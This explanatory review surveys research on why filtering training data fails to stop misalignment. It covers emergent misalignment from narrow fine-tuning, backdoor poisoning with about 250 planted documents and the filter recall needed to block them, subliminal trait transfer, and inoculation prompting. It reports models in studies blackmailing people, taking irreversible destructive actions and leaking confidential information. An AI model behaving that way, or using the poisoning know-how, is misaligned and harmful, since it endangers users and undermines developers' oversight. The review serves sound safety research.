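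The case for filtering is stronger for text that would help a misaligned model succeed. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help a model infer when someone is watching. Training the model on examples of good behaviour would not remove that knowledge.

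## How much bad data is enough to change a model?

Every filter lets some bad text through, so developers need to know how much is enough to change a model's behaviour. In experiments, the amount has ranged from 90 short examples to several thousand, depending on whether the rest of the data contradicts the bad examples and how closely the tests resemble them.

### Narrow training with broad effects

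In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that had a security flaw the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduces one example, in which the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the assistant's code also lets everyone on the computer change the copy.

After this training, the model wrote insecure code about 80 per cent of the time, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a news summary of the work. It also gave bad answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recalls that some of these answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad bad behaviour that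 appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

Betley and colleagues also built two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code, and training on it caused no broad misalignment. The other kept the insecure code, but users asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Models trained on this set showed no broad misalignment in the original tests either. Since the code was the same as in the harmful dataset, the flaws alone can't explain the effect. They suggested that the apparent intention matters, because an assistant seems malicious when it hides flaws from a trusting user but not when it supplies them to a teacher who asked.

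Training on bad advice misaligns a model at least as effectively as training on bad code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Both kinds of wrong answer caused broad misalignment, but correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car advice, for instance, suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder to filter out, had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), misalignment rates ranged from 17 to 35 per cent across models and subjects.

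Harmless examples can also cause misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This caused some emergent misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not. A filter for harmful content is not designed to remove such examples.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare which patterns were active inside GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. The pattern that most strongly controlled misalignment is normally active on quotes from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, some of them bad. In their account, fine-tuning on wrong answers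 strengthens a bad character because that makes the wrong answers more probable, and this also makes the character's other habits more likely.

Several findings fit this account, including evidence cited in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) that separately trained misaligned models shift their activations in nearly the same direction. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the cause as unresolved, because the evidence for each rival explanation comes from a different combination of models, data and training methods. If Wang and colleagues are right, a small amount of bad data can have a large effect, since it only has to strengthen a character the model has already learned.

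### What share of the data has to be bad?

Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the examples were bad. With insecure code, even three quarters caused only mild misalignment. At 5 per cent, or 300 examples, the models still scored zero on the misalignment test, but the bad-character pattern was already noticeably more active. Monitoring such patterns could therefore warn a developer earlier than questioning the model would.

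A developer would probably notice if a quarter of a dataset was wrong, but these thresholds depend heavily on the test. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the resulting models eight general questions. Even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1 per cent.

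The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. With 20 per cent insecure code in the training data, the misalignment rates rose to 22.3 per cent for GPT-4o and 31.2 per cent for GPT-4.1. With 90 per cent insecure code, the rates were 25.0 per cent and 43.3 per cent. Some misalignment remained even with 5 per cent. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, because it appears only when something in the prompt resembles the bad training data. The helpful conversations looked much like the ordinary test questions, so they probably taught the model to behave well on such questions without changing what it had learned from the code.

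The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After training on this data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip. To find this problem, a developer would have to know or guess what the bad examples had in common.

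Some bad examples contribute more to emergent misalignment than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) estimated each example's contribution, then retrained the models on data filtered by these estimates. Misalignment became substantially stronger or weaker depending on which examples they removed. A simpler method, scoring how harmful each example looked, also identified influential ones. The influence estimates worked best on the model used to produce them, so a developer might have to recalculate them for each new model.

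### Repairing the model

Wang and colleagues found that a little good data could undo much of the damage. They took a GPT-4o model that insecure code had made misaligned and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1 per cent, from a single ambiguous answer. Training on the same amount of correct health advice instead left a score of 0.5 per cent. The habit of writing insecure code was harder to remove than the broad misalignment. After further training, the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code.

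Dubiński and colleagues tried a similar repair with up to 10,000 helpful conversations. GPT-4o then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With the Python instruction the rate was about ten times higher, but still only 0.41 per cent. When they instead mixed the conversations with a smaller share of insecure code, that rate was 22.3 per cent, so good examples seem to help much more when they come last. This fits Wang and colleagues' advice to check data most carefully near the end of training.

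### Harmless facts that add up

A model can also pick up a harmful character from facts that are individually harmless. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described a dataset of 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. Each question asked for an unusual answer format. The researchers mixed these with 3,000 ordinary examples, so the Hitler examples made up only 2.9 per cent of the data.

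Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1. The trained model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. When prompted to use the unusual format, it gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time, and 11 per cent of its answers to general questions were misaligned.

One way to understand this is to treat the model as estimating who is speaking. If the facts are independent, each one multiplies the odds in favour of a particular speaker:

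odds after n facts = starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × r_n

Here r is how many times more likely that speaker is to give the answer than someone else. Suppose the starting odds that the speaker is Hitler are one to a million, and he is five times as likely as another speaker to give each answer. After one answer, the odds are five to a million. After nine they are about two to one, and after twelve they are 244 to one. The probability that the speaker is Hitler therefore rises from near zero to near one within a few examples.

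Something similar happens without any training. The online post *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* describes a test in which such facts were put in the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B. As the number of facts increased, the model's identification with Hitler rose along an S-shaped curve, with the turning point at about six facts. With 32 facts, 20 to 30 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were aligned, compared with 70 to 80 per cent for GPT-4.1.

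A filter that checks one example at a time would keep the statement that the assistant likes Wagner, even if it classified harmfulness perfectly, because many people like Wagner and the statement is harmless by itself. The problem resembles Young's example of harmless documents that become dangerous in combination. To catch it, a filter would have to group related examples and check what they have in common. This might be manageable for a small fine-tuning dataset from one contributor, but it would be much harder for a web corpus. Most biographical facts on the web are probably less of a risk, because the text presents them as facts about someone else, not the assistant.

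### Planted documents

People who plant text on the web control how much they publish, but not what share of a training corpus it becomes. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested which matters more. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in their training data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. In this case, the model was supposed to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

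One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. The larger models trained on more text, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The extra clean text did not weaken the backdoor, perhaps because larger models also learn more from each example.

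The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other tests. In one, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

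Gibberish is easy to notice and of limited use to an attacker. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without any post-training. Their main experiment therefore doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a finished assistant deceive its users, or that such a backdoor would survive post-training.

Two differences may explain why this result seems to conflict with the experiments in which a quarter of the health advice had to be wrong. In those experiments, Wang and colleagues kept the size of the dataset fixed, so the number and share of bad examples rose together. Their correct health advice also contradicted the incorrect advice, whereas ordinary web pages contain no evidence about what follows a phrase that never appears in them. Nothing contradicted the 2 per cent of contrary examples in the experiments by Baines and colleagues either.

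If the number of documents is what counts, a filter has to meet an absolute target. Suppose an attacker plants N documents and the filter has a recall of R, so it catches that share of them. The number that get through is N × (1 − R). Keeping it below 250 requires

R > 1 − 250/N

The threshold in the gibberish experiment lies between 100 and 250 documents, so the table also shows the recall needed to let through no more than 100.

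| Planted documents | Recall needed to let through fewer than 250 | Recall needed to let through at most 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | above 75% | 90% |
| 10,000 | above 97.5% | 99% |
| 100,000 | above 99.75% | 99.9% |

The biology keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* had a recall of 98 per cent on test documents. At that rate, 200 of 10,000 planted documents would get through, which might be enough to change a model. That list was also designed for a known subject, whereas a developer screening for planted text usually knows neither the trigger nor the intended behaviour. Average recall can also mislead, because documents planted by one person probably resemble each other, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or hardly any. Limiting how much text any one source can contribute would reduce the number of planted documents without requiring the developer to recognise them.

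Current detectors often fall well short of these targets. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several on a mathematics dataset, and even the most promising missed most of the 100 planted examples. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

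### When clean data makes the problem worse

Diluting bad data with clean data as a precaution can backfire. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where bad examples had little effect until the researchers added clean ones.

Their simplest case is a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The researchers fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and wrongly labelled 7. The data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When they added the patch to new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8 per cent of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised that figure to 60.5 per cent. Adding 9,000 images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it from 9.8 to 6.2 per cent.

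In the original data, the network could predict the label 7 from either the patch or the shapes of the digits 0 to 4. The clean images ruled out the shapes, so the network learned to associate the label with the patch.

Clarke and colleagues saw the same thing in language models. In one experiment, they trained models on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for the names of birds and the assistant gave names that had gone out of use since the 19th century. After this training, at most 10 per cent of the models' answers to Michael on other subjects sounded as if they came from that century. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users got names still in use, the rate rose to 71.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 77.3 per cent for Gemma-3-4b-it, but stayed low for users with other names. The effect also occurred with traits that a teacher model passed on through apparently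 unrelated text.

The researchers offer a simplified statistical model of the effect. It estimates L, the fraction of the unwanted trait that the trained model shows when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)]

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. q runs from 0, when the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, when they are the same kind of task. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to train the model to attribute the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set a to 50 and c to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. Adding 10,000 clean examples of the same kind raises L to 0.69, but adding unrelated examples leaves it at 0.03.

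The formula matches the general shape of the results but can't explain, for example, why a large enough number of poisoned examples sometimes worked without any clean data. Apart from the digit network, the experiments used two small language models and tested only fine-tuning. Pretraining may rarely provide the close contrast that the effect needs, because most web text is unlike any particular set of planted documents. In the bird experiment, general instruction data had no effect.

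Even so, the results expose a weakness in testing a suspicious batch of data by training a small model on it. A developer might see nothing wrong, add the batch to a larger dataset that contains similar clean examples, and so create a backdoor that the test could not have revealed. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify where examples came from, such as distinctive templates, before mixing data from different sources, but they have not tested this.

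### Asking for the bad behaviour

Sometimes a developer can't remove bad examples without losing something useful. Code that cheats on its tests, for instance, can still teach a model correct syntax. With inoculation prompting, the developer keeps such examples but adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to their prompts, then leaves that instruction out when people use the finished model. Betley and colleagues' control dataset, in which users asked for insecure code, worked in much the same way.

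In a harmless example, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but later answered in English. The instruction had already made Spanish likely, so the loss on Spanish words was low and the model had little left to learn from them.

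The instruction works only if the model connects it with the behaviour. Tan and colleagues taught another model that a character called Alice writes in capitals. Prompts that relied on this connection could inoculate the model only after it had learned about Alice.

To prevent emergent misalignment, the researchers trained models with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This greatly reduced the broader misalignment caused by training on insecure code, cheating on tasks and unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, including writing insecure code when nobody asked for it. The method also worked against a backdoor, and the researchers didn't have to identify the bad examples or the trigger. In every training prompt, they told the model that it was evil only when the user's message contained an unusual token. Instructions that did not mention a trigger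 were much less effective.

A second paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews, cheating, sycophancy and toxicity. In the most striking case, the team trained Qwen-2-7B only on programs written to pass one visible test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before.

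Small changes in wording could matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the instruction that most strongly produces the bad behaviour in the model before it is trained. In four of the five cases they tested, how strongly an instruction did this correlated with how well it inoculated the model, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The method did not predict inoculation in the fifth case, where the untrained model did not follow the instructions.

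Inoculation prompting may suppress propensities better than filtering does. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) altered 5 per cent of the post-training data to teach a model traits such as cheerfulness or overconfidence, then tried several ways of suppressing each trait. Inoculation prompting suppressed broad traits more reliably than filtering out individual tokens did. This would be expected if a trait like overconfidence depends on a whole response and not on a few words that a filter can remove.

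But to use inoculation, developers have to know what behaviour they want to prevent, and the method can make a model easier to misuse. Wichers and colleagues checked six models and found that inoculation made two of them more likely to behave badly when prompted to. Early experiments also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training.

The bad behaviour can also return without such a request. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it on insecure code, and it later gave misaligned answers when told "You are a direct, honest assistant". They also tried the method on the 90 questions about Hitler, using the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, this almost entirely stopped the model from calling itself Hitler when it had no standing instructions. With the training instruction restored, it called itself Hitler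 nearly 100 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for a model that had not been inoculated. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the character back.

Betley and colleagues' control dataset had a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when a question came with a note about preparing material for a class. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect. After O'Brien and colleagues moved inoculation to midtraining, some unwanted behaviour also appeared when later prompts resembled the training prompts.

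Clean data can also strengthen the unwanted association between an instruction and misaligned behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating with an inoculation instruction, and 6.7 per cent of its answers under that instruction were misaligned. When honest answers with an ordinary instruction made up four fifths of the training data, the figure rose to 15.7 per cent. Under the ordinary instruction, the misalignment rate stayed close to that of the untrained model.

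Adding the inoculation instruction to every example, good and bad, would remove that contrast. Wichers and colleagues found that adding it to clean data did not significantly reduce performance on their main tasks, though in one case the model became worse at following instructions in general. Neither team tested whether adding the instruction to every example would stop it from becoming a trigger.

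## Why do unwanted traits survive when the examples that show them are removed?

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher, because such text is cheap and they can produce as much as they need. In many experiments, deleting every response that showed an unwanted trait of the teacher's made little difference, because the teacher's other responses were enough to pass the trait on. Replacing the suspect responses with another model's worked much better.

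### A love of owls in a list of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers. They then trained a student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on only the remaining numbers. According to Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Broadly misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

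The instruction to love owls slightly shifts the probabilities of everything the teacher writes, including the digits it picks. The student learns to reproduce those shifts. Its answers about numbers and animals depend on many of the same parameters, so learning to match the teacher's digits can also change what it says about animals.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a simplified version of this. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and training then changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ. Take any set of prompts, such as lists of numbers, and let J be the table of how much each of the model's outputs changes when each parameter moves slightly. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student's training reduces half the squared difference between them, one gradient step with learning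 rate η changes its parameters by

δ = η Jᵀ(JΔ)

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The dot product of the two changes, worked out in the same way as for persona vectors, is positive if they point in broadly the same direction. Here it is

Δ · δ = η × |JΔ|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. The product is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on these outputs. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) states the same result in terms of distance: if the product is positive, a small enough step brings the student's parameters closer to the teacher's. If the teacher's change was a gradient step towards some trait, then to first order the student's step can't weaken that trait in the student.

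A model with two parameters, a and b, shows why the starting point matters. Suppose its output on number prompts is 3a + b and its liking for owls is b. Training raises the teacher's b by 1, which also raises its number output by 1. Following the gradient, a student with the same starting point matches that output by raising a by 0.3 and b by 0.1, since 3 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 1. Its liking for owls therefore rises by a tenth as much as the teacher's. A student that started elsewhere might have a number output of 3a − b. Its gradient step would raise a by 0.3 and lower b by 0.1, so training on the same numbers would make it like owls less.

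The theorem covers only one small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps could drift away from the teacher's change, but most did not in the small image model studied in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). The students copied only outputs unrelated to recognising digits, yet learned to recognise 55 per cent of handwritten digits on average, where guessing would give 10. On 78 per cent of steps, imitating the teacher also pushed the student towards recognising digits. The directions for imitating the teacher and for recognising digits were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075 (1 would mean the same direction), so a very slight bias seems to add up over many steps.

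The theorem also assumes that the teacher's parameters changed, whereas the owl-loving teacher only had an instruction in its prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) connects the two cases by proposing that the instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's activations, and that training on the numbers builds part of that vector into the student. Measurements in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) support this. Across 30 students, the constant shift in activations had a cosine similarity of 0.63 with the shift that the teacher's instruction caused, and covered about a quarter of the distance.

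### Does it depend on low-rank fine-tuning?

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap alternative to retraining all of a model's parameters. It freezes each of the model's weight matrices, W₀, and learns a small addition:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

B and A are thin matrices, and α controls the size of the addition. The rank r is the number of independent directions in which the addition can change the matrix.

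In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from LoRA. Student models acquired a love of cats best at rank 8 and a love of eagles best at rank 64. Transfer was weaker at lower and higher ranks and disappeared when they retrained all the parameters. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf as its favourite animal 50.4 per cent of the time with the standing instruction used in training and 12.9 per cent of the time without it, compared with 8.9 per cent for the untrained model.

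Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, attributed the pattern across ranks to the learning rate. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87 per cent of the time, while a fully retrained student did so 3 per cent of the time. The fully retrained student also acquired a strong preference for cats when it was trained on 500,000 sequences. Training on 10,000 sequences 40 times did not have the same effect, so the number of different examples seems to matter more than the number of training steps.

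Feng and colleagues think that anything that pushes a student towards simple solutions strengthens the transfer. A student with few examples and many free parameters can memorise the numbers one by one. With more examples or fewer parameters, it is simpler to learn the love of cats, the one change that accounts for all the numbers. They have not tested this explanation directly. Whether or not it is right, LoRA isn't necessary for subliminal learning, although Nief and colleagues were right that training settings can make it appear or vanish. This is another reason a small trial can miss a problem that appears in the full run.

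### Paraphrases and agents

Few developers train on random numbers, but ordinary text can have the same effect. Gisler and colleagues had a teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other subjects. They kept only the paraphrases that a second model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness. Students trained on the result chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a teacher with no preference. The gain was 11 points for eagles but only 2 or 3 for wolves and elephants, and for owls it could have been chance.

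The teachers then paraphrased sentences that insulted their favourite animal, such as one calling dolphins vicious bullies. Students still came to prefer dolphins by 18 points and eagles by 13. A check with another model found that fewer than 0.5 per cent of the paraphrases had softened the insult. A filter that judges meaning would have no basis for removing these sentences, or would classify them as evidence of the opposite preference. But the experiment again used the same model as teacher and student, and the preferences it tested were harmless.

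Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether a habit of destructive actions could survive filtering. They trained a teacher agent on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right choice, then had it write 400 plans for safe tasks such as reading files and preparing reports. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "wipe". Student models trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5 per cent of ambiguous cases, such as dealing with a suspicious file, compared with 1.2 per cent for the original model.

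Results ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 per cent across training runs. A control experiment showed that some of the increase came from this kind of training in general, not from the teacher's bias. This general effect disappeared in a more realistic test, where agents could investigate a problem before acting and their commands took effect in a simulated system. In that test, the students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9 per cent of attempts, compared with 6.4 per cent for the original model.

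The filter rejected between 39 and 84 per cent of the biased teachers' plans, but at most 1 per cent of the control teachers' plans. A developer who recorded how many plans the filter removed, instead of looking only at those that survived, would therefore have good reason to distrust the teacher.

### Transfer between model families

Using a teacher from another company weakens the transfer of traits but may not prevent it, because traits can pass between models with different starting points. Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer through numbers between different base models. But more data strengthened the transfer between copies of the same model, so it might do so between different models too.

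Ordinary prose passes traits between model families more easily than numbers do. Andrew Draganov and colleagues showed in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) that a teacher model's liking for a country, for example, can reach students from other families through its answers to everyday questions, even after filters have removed every answer that seems to hint at it. This transfer probably works differently from transfer through numbers. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that simple text embeddings, which represent the meaning of words as lists of numbers, can reveal the topic of the hidden bias. The filtered answers therefore still contain traces of meaning that are too faint for the filters to catch in any single answer.

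### Deleting or replacing responses in Gemini's training data

The teachers discussed so far had traits that researchers deliberately gave them. In June 2026, Josh Engels and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reported on traits that Gemini models had picked up on their own. They focused on the SFT stage. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* attributes most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour to SFT and pretraining together.

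The study covered three traits in Gemini. The model expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong. It doubted that the year was 2026 when summarising documents that carried that date. It also blackmailed people in a version of Anthropic's fictional test scenario.

The researchers took 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, a model that showed neither date confusion nor blackmail. They trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on these prompts several times, changing only which model wrote the responses. With responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the student confused dates and blackmailed people. With the original Olmo responses, which came from two other companies' models, it largely did neither. Tests with responses from two further models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, confirmed that the choice of teacher mattered. Distress, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed,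 whichever model wrote the responses.

The researchers next looked for the responses that caused each trait. For date confusion, they picked the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where a response involved role play. Using Gemini's responses to these prompts and Olmo's to all the others was enough to produce the trait, and swapping the two sources removed it. But deleting the same prompts changed almost nothing.

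In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Arthur Conmy got a very similar result with models that anyone can download. The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, blackmailed people nearly every time. Training Nemotron 3 Super, a student from another model family, on the teacher's responses to 20,000 ordinary prompts raised the student's blackmail rate from about 5 to 26 per cent. About 4 per cent of those prompts involved role play.

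| Treatment of the role-play prompts | Student's blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Kept with the teacher's responses | 25.8% |
| Deleted | 26.2% |
| Kept with responses from Qwen3.5-9B | 8.7% |

Qwen3.5-9B itself blackmailed people 2 per cent of the time, so replacing the responses helped a lot but did not remove everything the student had learned.

The most likely reason for the difference is that deletion doesn't show the student model what to do instead. A student that has seen no role play must still respond when a situation calls for it, and it has thousands of other responses from the same teacher to generalise from. A replacement shows it different conduct in that kind of situation. But a developer must first find the right prompts, and Conmy remarks that the link between role play and blackmail was not obvious in advance.

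### Which explanations remain

Google DeepMind considered seven reasons why filtering might fail. The table shows how each fares for date confusion and blackmail.

| Possible explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Pretraining fixed the trait, whatever came later | Ruled out, because other models' responses removed it |
| The prompts don't show how to behave in the test, so the student falls back on pretraining | Ruled out, because the same prompts gave different results with different responses |
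| Certain prompts cause the trait merely by being there | Ruled out in the same way |
| Subliminal learning | Unlikely, because teacher and student had different starting points |
| The student learns that it is Gemini and acts on what it has read about Gemini | Unlikely in its simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
| The student infers a character from all the responses, and that character also has the trait | Still possible |
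| Mild examples of the trait get past the filter | Still possible |

Distress is different because it depended on the prompts. It could come from what Gemini's own SFT prompts leave unspecified, or from frustrated responses that only those prompts provoke.

Conmy trained a Qwen model on responses from Gemma 3 27B, which readily expresses distress, and the Qwen model became more negative too. Removing every response that mentioned Gemma or Google stopped the Qwen model from identifying as Gemma but left it just as negative, so its negativity didn't come from identifying as Gemma.

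He also tested stricter filtering. One pass with a model as judge removed 1,011 of 20,000 responses for negative emotion. Combining several passes removed 1,988, and nearly all of the extra ones were borderline. The student's average score still fell only from 0.68 to 0.63 out of 10. If mild examples are to blame, they must be too mild for a judge to detect even when asked to look for them.

The third trait Conmy studied is the hardest to explain by leftover examples. Qwen3.5-9B often repeats false official claims when asked about subjects that are sensitive in China. A filter found only 4 such responses among the 20,000 used for training, and Conmy removed them. The student, a small Llama model, still denied about 35 per cent of the documented facts in the test, compared with 1 per cent before training. Adding 660 questions about China with an honest model's answers reduced the rate to about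 5 per cent, while adding the same questions with Qwen's answers raised it to 48 per cent. These results fit the idea that a student infers a general character, although Conmy notes that responses about politics in general might be responsible.

### Harmless steps from a harmful agent

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) tested whether records of an agent's work are safe to train on once the harmful steps are removed. Each record listed commands and their results, without written reasoning. In one, an agent analysing students' coursework also looked up what another program was doing and slowed it down. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 such records, then removed the harmful steps to make a second dataset. It also used the same tasks to write a third dataset that was harmless from the start.

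Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on each and ran it 1,000 times through a scenario in which it could leak confidential information.

| Training data | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Records with harmful steps | 24.9% |
| The same records, harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Records written as harmless by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Records written as harmless by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
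| ToolACE, a public collection of tool-use examples | 7.3% |

Removing the harmful steps had no measurable effect on the rate, so those steps can't be what raised it. More than half of the increase also appeared with records that were harmless from the start, so only the last 9 points or so, from 15.5 to 24.6 per cent, can be attributed to how the teacher wrote when it was asked to include harmful actions. Dixit suspects that the difference in writing lies in the choice of words or the order of the commands, but tested neither.

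The study also used a single student model. Its scenario had only one wording, so running it 1,000 times gives little evidence about other situations. The models showed no scheming in a separate set of tests, and blackmail stayed below 3 per cent throughout.

### Why data attribution struggles

If a trait comes from responses that look harmless, a developer might try to find them by their effects. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, usually by approximating what would happen if the developer removed it and trained again. For a trait of strength T in a model trained on a dataset D, the score of example z is

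score(z) = T(D) − T(D without z)

Influence functions, which helped to find planted bad advice, estimate how removing a training example would change a model, without retraining it. Google DeepMind explains why such methods are poorly suited to traits like Gemini's. If any large enough part of the data can cause a trait, removing a few examples changes nothing, so every example gets an influence score near zero.

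Suppose, for illustration, that n responses from a teacher model produce a trait of strength n/(n + 100). With 10,000 responses, the strength is 0.99. Removing one response lowers it by about one millionth. If each response is scored by the effect of removing it alone, the 10,000 scores add up to only about 0.01, even though the responses together cause the whole trait. Deleting half of them leaves a strength of 0.98, and the developer would have to delete 9,900 to bring it down to 0.5.

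When researchers mixed responses from Gemini and Olmo at random, a fairly small share from Gemini was enough to produce Gemini's tendency to blackmail. In one test, using Gemini's responses for just 89 prompts where one of the models had refused a request raised the blackmail rate. Date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, so a small group of responses was enough only if it was about dates.

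Engels and Nanda's method of swapping responses avoids part of this problem. It can change any amount of the data while keeping the prompts the same, and replacing a response changes the model more than deleting the example does. But it is slow, because someone has to guess which group of prompts matters and then train a new model to check each guess.

### Choosing and testing the teacher

Because the remaining responses can carry a trait, Gisler and colleagues suggest directly testing the teacher, the model that wrote them, for unwanted traits. In the Gemini experiments, students' scores broadly followed their teachers', so such a test would have given a useful warning. A good result for the teacher wouldn't have guaranteed one for the student, though, because the students tended to blackmail people more often than their teachers did.

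A developer could also use different teachers for different prompts, as Conmy did with his questions about China. The teacher can have other faults as long as it lacks the one the developer wants to avoid.

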